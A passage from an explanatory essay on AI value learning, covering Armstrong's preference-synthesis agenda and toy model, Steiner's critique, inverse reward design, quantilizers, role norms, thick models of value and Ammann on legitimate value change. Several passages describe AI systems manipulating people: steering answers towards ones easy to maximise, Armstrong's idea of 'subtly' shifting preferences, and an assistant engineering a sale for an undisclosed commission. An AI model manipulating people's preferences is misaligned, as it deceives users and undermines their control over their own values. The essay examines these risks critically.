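The plan starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor, and has a weight for how strongly the person feels about the difference. Armstrong looks for these comparisons in the mental models people use when they think about a choice, because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal them. A system would also have to work out what the ideas in those models refer to, a task known as symbol grounding. Armstrong suggests doing this by finding the facts about the world that each idea reliably tracks.

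People have no ready opinion on most questions, so the system must ask them or predict what they would say. Armstrong allows only brief hypothetical questions, such as "Imagine that you and your family are in space", without a long story leading up to them. A long conversation can create a preference instead of revealing one the person already had, and a system that will later maximise the answers has an incentive to steer people towards answers that are easy to maximise.

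Machine learning would then group similar preferences and extend them to new situations. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in general. Some ideas extend badly, so Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. For example, someone who likes "natural" products may really care about health, tradition and pollution, which still make sense in a world of unfamiliar technology even if "natural" no longer does.

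Armstrong combines conflicting preferences in a weighted sum, which often produces a compromise. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. He treats preferences about one's own identity more carefully because they seem more fragile, and suggests combining them with something close to a minimum, so that plenty of one cannot make up for the loss of another.

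In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the procedure to a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube on the floor, with a weight of 12, and a cube on the floor to one in the wrong bin, also with a weight of 12. These steps add up to 24, but when the robot compares the two bins directly, the weight is only 20. No set of scores fits all three answers, so the procedure chooses the scores that come closest. If $w_i$ is the weight of an answer and $d_i$ is the difference between the two scores it compares, the procedure minimises

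$$\sum_i w_i\,(d_i - w_i)^2$$

With the floor at zero, the right bin scores 10.46 and the wrong bin −10.46. The direct comparison alone would have given 10, and the other two would have given 12.

Meta-preferences change the weights before this calculation. The robot cares less about eggs than cubes, so each egg weight is 3 lower than the matching cube weight. It also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating eggs and cubes alike. This lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1, which shrinks the gap from 3 to 1. A weight of 1.5 would have closed it. A meta-preference can therefore move other preferences only as far as its own strength allows. Armstrong says that a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

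### One bias disowned, one endorsed

Suppose the house owner's assistant asks her brief questions about whether to stay in her house or move to a flat. Two of her reasons for staying might count as biases. She is sentimental about the house and likes being that way. She also hates parting with anything she owns, even broken chairs, and wishes she didn't.

| Reason | Favours | Weight at first | Meta-preference | Final weight |
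|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stairs | Flat | 5 | None | 5 |
| Money from the sale | Flat | 3 | None | 3 |
| Sentiment about the house | House | 5 | Endorses it, weight 1 | 6 |
| Hates parting with possessions | House | 4 | Disowns it, weight 3 | 1 |

The house scores higher before the adjustment, 9 to 8, and the flat scores higher after it, 8 to 7. The bias she disowns still counts a little because her wish to be rid of it is weaker than the bias itself. If that wish had been half as strong, the house would still have scored higher, so the decision depends on measuring a fairly vague wish quite precisely.

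Correcting a false belief can change the result again. If the money matters to her only because she wrongly thinks her pension is about to run out, that reason no longer counts and the house scores higher, 7 to 5. In Armstrong's own example, a person wants to date someone because they believe it would make them happy and respected. The procedure records happiness and respect as the real preferences, and steers the person away from the relationship if the belief is wrong.

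People can also have preferences about how the system combines their answers. In the toy model, one such preference reduces each weight by the standard deviation of the robot's answers to different phrasings of the same question. Suppose half of the phrasings make the house owner think like a seller, who wants £700,000, and half make her think like a chooser, who values the house at £307,000. The average is £503,500 and the standard deviation is £196,500, so the deduction leaves £307,000, exactly the chooser's value. She would refuse an offer of £400,000 based on the average but accept it after the deduction. Applying the rule therefore decides the dispute about the endowment effect in the economist's favour without any argument for that side, even though the rule seems like a neutral way to discount unstable answers.

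Armstrong also considered asking the person directly to resolve contradictions. In *Toy model #6*, the system explains the conflict and the person decides, but the decision may depend on how the system phrases the explanation. Phrasing may also have influenced the people who read Savage's or Allais's argument.

The procedure mainly reduces deletion error, since a preference loses weight only if it rests on a false belief, concerns an extreme situation or conflicts with something else the person wants. It also removes two kinds of retention error, factual mistakes and biases people disown, but it leaves moral errors in place. Armstrong acknowledges that if the person is bigoted or selfish, the utility function will be too, and that if the person is evil, it "will reflect that evilness". He would remove wishes to harm others at a later stage, when combining different people's utility functions.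 That might protect the newcomer in the hostile town, but someone other than the residents would then decide which of their preferences count.

### Steiner's doubts

Charlie Steiner likes Armstrong's agenda better than most value learning proposals, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* he doubts that it is the right kind of plan. It looks to him like another list of hand-designed parts, and he compares it to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. Researchers spent years trying to make computers recognise images with hand-designed features and steps that people could follow, but much larger models with far fewer hand-designed parts worked better.

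Steiner thinks researchers don't yet understand how to make a system describe people at the right level of detail. A person who wants to be healthy isn't thinking about the state of each organ. For now, a system that learned "keep the organs as they are" would usually act like one that learned "keep this person healthy". With better technology, someone who values health might be happy to become a cyborg, but the system that learned to preserve organs would stop them. Steiner expects training for accurate prediction to push a system towards the more detailed description. The system could then extend people's values in ways they would not.

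Steiner also distrusts the meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a system acted on them, so adding more layers of such advice makes him trust the result less. A commenter replied that a system could find the cases where reasonable interpretations disagree and ask people about those. Steiner answered that people may give confident but poor answers in exactly those cases.

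Armstrong wanted his agenda to cover every step roughly before perfecting any of them, and thought machine learning could fill many of the gaps. When a reader asked how machine learning could extend a concern for conscious experience to every possible physical system, he conceded that it could not yet do this and treated the problem as part of symbol grounding.

His main defence is that a rough version of the procedure may be good enough. Suppose an AI considers ending all meaningful human contact because relationships sometimes hurt. People can easily see that this would violate their preferences, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. This defence works only if the AI is already trying to follow the ideal version of the procedure. A system that maximises a flawed utility function built beforehand may understand the flaw and still have no reason to correct it.

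Armstrong's later work moved towards Steiner's example of health. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he discusses "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a goal break down in new circumstances. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts safely.

The toy robot shows how tidying up preferences can make this harder. Strange objects, some alive and some glowing, begin to arrive on its conveyor belt, and it can press a button to keep them out. If the robot dislikes letting cubes leave the room on the belt, a cautious version will press the button in case the strange objects count as cubes. But the robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, for considering only the bins. That weight is enough to delete its preferences about the belt, which removes its reason to press the button.

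### Caution about whatever training left out

Other researchers have tried to build such caution into the system from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice trains a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass but forgets about lava, which the robot later encounters.

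They assume that Alice is likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she really likes in training. Let $w$ be a candidate for her true reward, as a list of weights for different kinds of ground. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each kind the robot crosses in training when it follows the reward she wrote. The probability that she would write that reward is proportional to

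$$e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more careful designer. The robot crosses no lava in training, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero. Her reward function therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot should stay as unsure about it as it was at the beginning.

The robot then chooses the route with the best result in the worst plausible case. Suppose each ordinary square is worth −1 point. A short route crosses four ordinary squares and one of lava, and a long route crosses ten ordinary squares. Lava might be worth −20, 0 or 20 points. These values average 0, so a robot that maximises the average score takes the short route, which scores −4 on average. In the worst case that route scores −24, so the cautious robot takes the long one, which always scores −10.

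This method protects directly against deletion error, because the robot does not treat something its designer left out as worthless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on simulated maps with 5 percent lava, after training on maps with none. Their robot hit lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no label for lava and had to work from 50 numbers describing each square. The task was much harder for both robots when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

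The method also helps when two features always occur together in training. In one test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The robot could not tell which sensor mattered, so it went to a target on which both agreed. Similarly, an assistant that had only seen someone choose family doctors who explain things well could recommend another such doctor. It would avoid guessing whether the person cares about having a family doctor or about clear explanations, but it would never suggest an excellent specialist.

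This kind of caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be valuable. If the unfamiliar square had held a pot of gold worth 20 points, the robot would have walked around it and scored 26 points less than on the short route. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges this problem and predicts that asking the designer further questions would help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related form of caution that favours actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

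The robot's caution also depends on how many reward functions it samples. It cannot examine every possible one, so it takes a random sample and plans for the worst one in it. A reward function with a 1 percent chance of being true has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of ten, and a 63 percent chance in a sample of 100. Once it appears, it counts as much as any other. The sample size therefore has roughly the same effect as the threshold for keeping doubtful preferences, although an engineer might choose it only to save computing time.

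A more serious difficulty is that the worst case depends on the system's reference point. Suppose the house is worth either £700,000 or £307,000 to its owner, and the offer is £400,000. If the assistant's reference point is keeping the house, selling either loses £300,000 or gains £93,000, so it refuses to avoid the possible loss. If its reference point is selling, refusing either gains £300,000 or loses £93,000, so it sells for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this problem and tried several reference points. Average behaviour in training worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were much like the training maps. Most people would choose keeping the house as the reference point, probably rightly, but that choice is a normative assumption in favour of the status quo.

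Inverse reward design does little about retention error. It assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, so if she consistently rewards something for a bad reason, the robot concludes that she wants it. It also considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of features, which cannot represent values that other goods depend on, such as boredom in Yudkowsky's example.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

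Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard a system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI designed to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would cause a crash if that were the most profitable plan. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human trader might come up with. It ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top few percent.

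If the AI picks from the top fraction $q$ of plans, no plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original distribution, whatever the utility function leaves out. When $q$ is 1 percent, for example, a plan that an ordinary trader would adopt once in 100,000 times can come up at most once in 1,000 times.

The railway junction with 20 switches shows the trade-off. It has 1,048,576 configurations, and the agent is wrong about only one, a crash that it scores highest. Suppose every configuration appears equally often in the original range.

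| Where the agent picks from | Chance of a crash | Average rank of the pick, by the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| All configurations | 1 in 1,048,576 | 50th percentile |
| Top 10% | About 1 in 105,000 | 95th percentile |
| Top 1% | About 1 in 10,500 | 99.5th percentile |
| Top 0.01% | About 1 in 105 | 99.995th percentile |
| The single best | Certain | Highest |

Picking from the top 1 percent sacrifices very little value here, but it sacrifices far more if the best plan is much better than the merely good ones, as a cure might be among hundreds of decent treatments. Risks also accumulate with repeated choices. An agent that reset the junction 1,000 times, picking from the top 1 percent each time, would have about a 9 percent chance of causing at least one crash. An introduction to the idea, *explained simply quantilizers*, notes that designers can adjust the percentage to suit their tolerance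 for risk, and describes the proposal as still theoretical.

Quantilizers limit the harm from both deletion and retention errors, provided that the harmful plan is rare in the original range of plans. In the junction with two switches, a quarter of the configurations are crashes, so picking from the top half raises the chance of a crash to 50 percent. Likewise, if 30 percent of ordinary advisers would tell the house owner to sell, every plan in the top tenth could be a sale, and an assistant that had missed her attachment to the house could still sell it. The method protects her from bizarre plans that no adviser would think of, but does little to protect her from a common mistake. If the original range comes from human behaviour, it also contains whatever people of the time commonly do wrong.

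### Norms for a role

Both methods still treat the goal as a reward or utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests instead aiming for the standard appropriate to a system's social role. A system with a narrow task would follow norms for that task, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. There would be many systems with different standards, instead of one powerful system that maximises everybody's combined preferences.

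People already judge human professionals in this way. A good estate agent tells the house owner what similar houses sell for, declares any commission and follows her instructions. The agent can do all this without knowing whether her attachment to the house is a bias. An assistant that met the same standard would neither delete her preference nor adopt it as its own goal. It would also be less likely to make some retention errors, because an agent must be honest with buyers even when the client wants to deceive them.

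The same proposal allows a system to leave some preferences incomplete. A utility function must give the house one value, but a system could instead store the range from £307,000 to £700,000 and ask her about any offer within it. This preserves uncertainty that would be lost in a single number but, like Bernheim and Rangel's standard, gives no answer on the offers she has received. Under the proposal, ordinary reward learning may be good enough for narrow tasks in which people are happy to trade one thing against another.

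Agreement on norms is also hard to reach, and a norm can be wrong. Slave owners in 1700 could have agreed on high standards for managing a plantation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would rule this out by requiring the agreement of everyone with a stake, including the slaves. Much of the protection against bad norms therefore depends on someone correctly deciding who has a stake. A person with unusual values faces a similar but smaller risk, since a standard that suits most clients may leave out something that matters only to that person.

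### Asking what a preference is about

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which record why someone prefers something and how their values fit together, so that a system can separate values from addictions, fads and social pressure. The paper argues that when economists try to clean up preferences, they rely on terms such as "full information" and "ancillary conditions" that already contain judgments about what is good for people. It proposes making such judgments openly, by stating what form a value must take without specifying which values people should have.

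It describes several possible requirements for values and for changes to them. Values might have to be part of living well, not just a means to something else. They might have to come from real moral situations or practices, or remain useful from many points of view. A change in values might have to improve on the earlier values, for example by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect, which would explain when each should come first.

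Klingefjord and colleagues have built an interview along these lines, which *Full-Stack Alignment* presents as a case study. A language model asks people how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. To identify "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", it asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, such as whether the answer is kind or supportive. Asking for preferences instead would produce a vote for or against abortion, and asking for values in free text might produce slogans.

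This could reduce the retention errors that Marklund and colleagues studied, in which a system mistakes a means for an end. An assistant that asked a traveller about airports would quickly learn that they matter only because of the holiday. It might also learn that the house owner thinks about her neighbours when she imagines living elsewhere. A flat on the same street could then preserve most of what she values.

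This approach also creates a new way to make deletion errors. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists tastes among the things to separate from values. Boredom with repetition looks like a taste, and few people would name it in an interview about what matters to them. Yet Yudkowsky thinks the future would be nearly worthless without it. Ned might also struggle to turn "I just want to die here" into a list of criteria. Any rule about what a value must look like will exclude some things that people care about but cannot easily explain. The proposal also describes thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

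### When correction changes the person

Armstrong noticed that people may reject a utility function simply because a machine tells them it is theirs, and suggested involving them in constructing it. He also wondered whether the AI should "subtly manipulate" people's preferences towards the function if its designers were confident that it was safe. A reader objected that people who discovered this would have good reason to trust the AI less. Manipulation would also change what correction means, since the system would be altering the person to fit its model instead of improving the model.

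A ban on all influence would not solve this, because people's values change anyway. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that real change is common. Someone may replace one value with another, add compassion to courage, or come to think that honesty rules out misleading truths as well as lies. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or a firm believer in strong policing. If either could happen, the child did not already have the adult's values, so the change is more than the unfolding of values that were present all along. People also keep meeting unfamiliar situations and have to form some attitude to each.

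To examine which preference changes are legitimate, Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommendation service offers and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so Ammann judges the process by how far each person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this standard, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

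The subtle manipulation that Armstrong considered would fail this test even if the new preferences were better, because people cannot redirect a process they don't know about. The test guards against an undetectable deletion error, in which a system removes a value by removing the person's attachment to it. Ammann accepts that the test would also forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful. One reader compared some worthwhile changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann saw the appeal of such cases but thought that giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

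Leaving people's values exactly as they are would also be a mistake. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. If an assistant always predicted the house owner's wishes from her past refusals and never mentioned a flat, it might contribute to value lock-in on the scale of one person.

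Suppose she spends a month in a flat and decides to sell her house. If she arranged the month because she suspected she might like living without stairs, and kept the house ready to return to, her change of mind resembles Daniel's. If a property company's assistant arranged it to earn a commission it never mentioned, the change is closer to Finley's. She might give the same answer in both cases if asked whether she is glad she moved.
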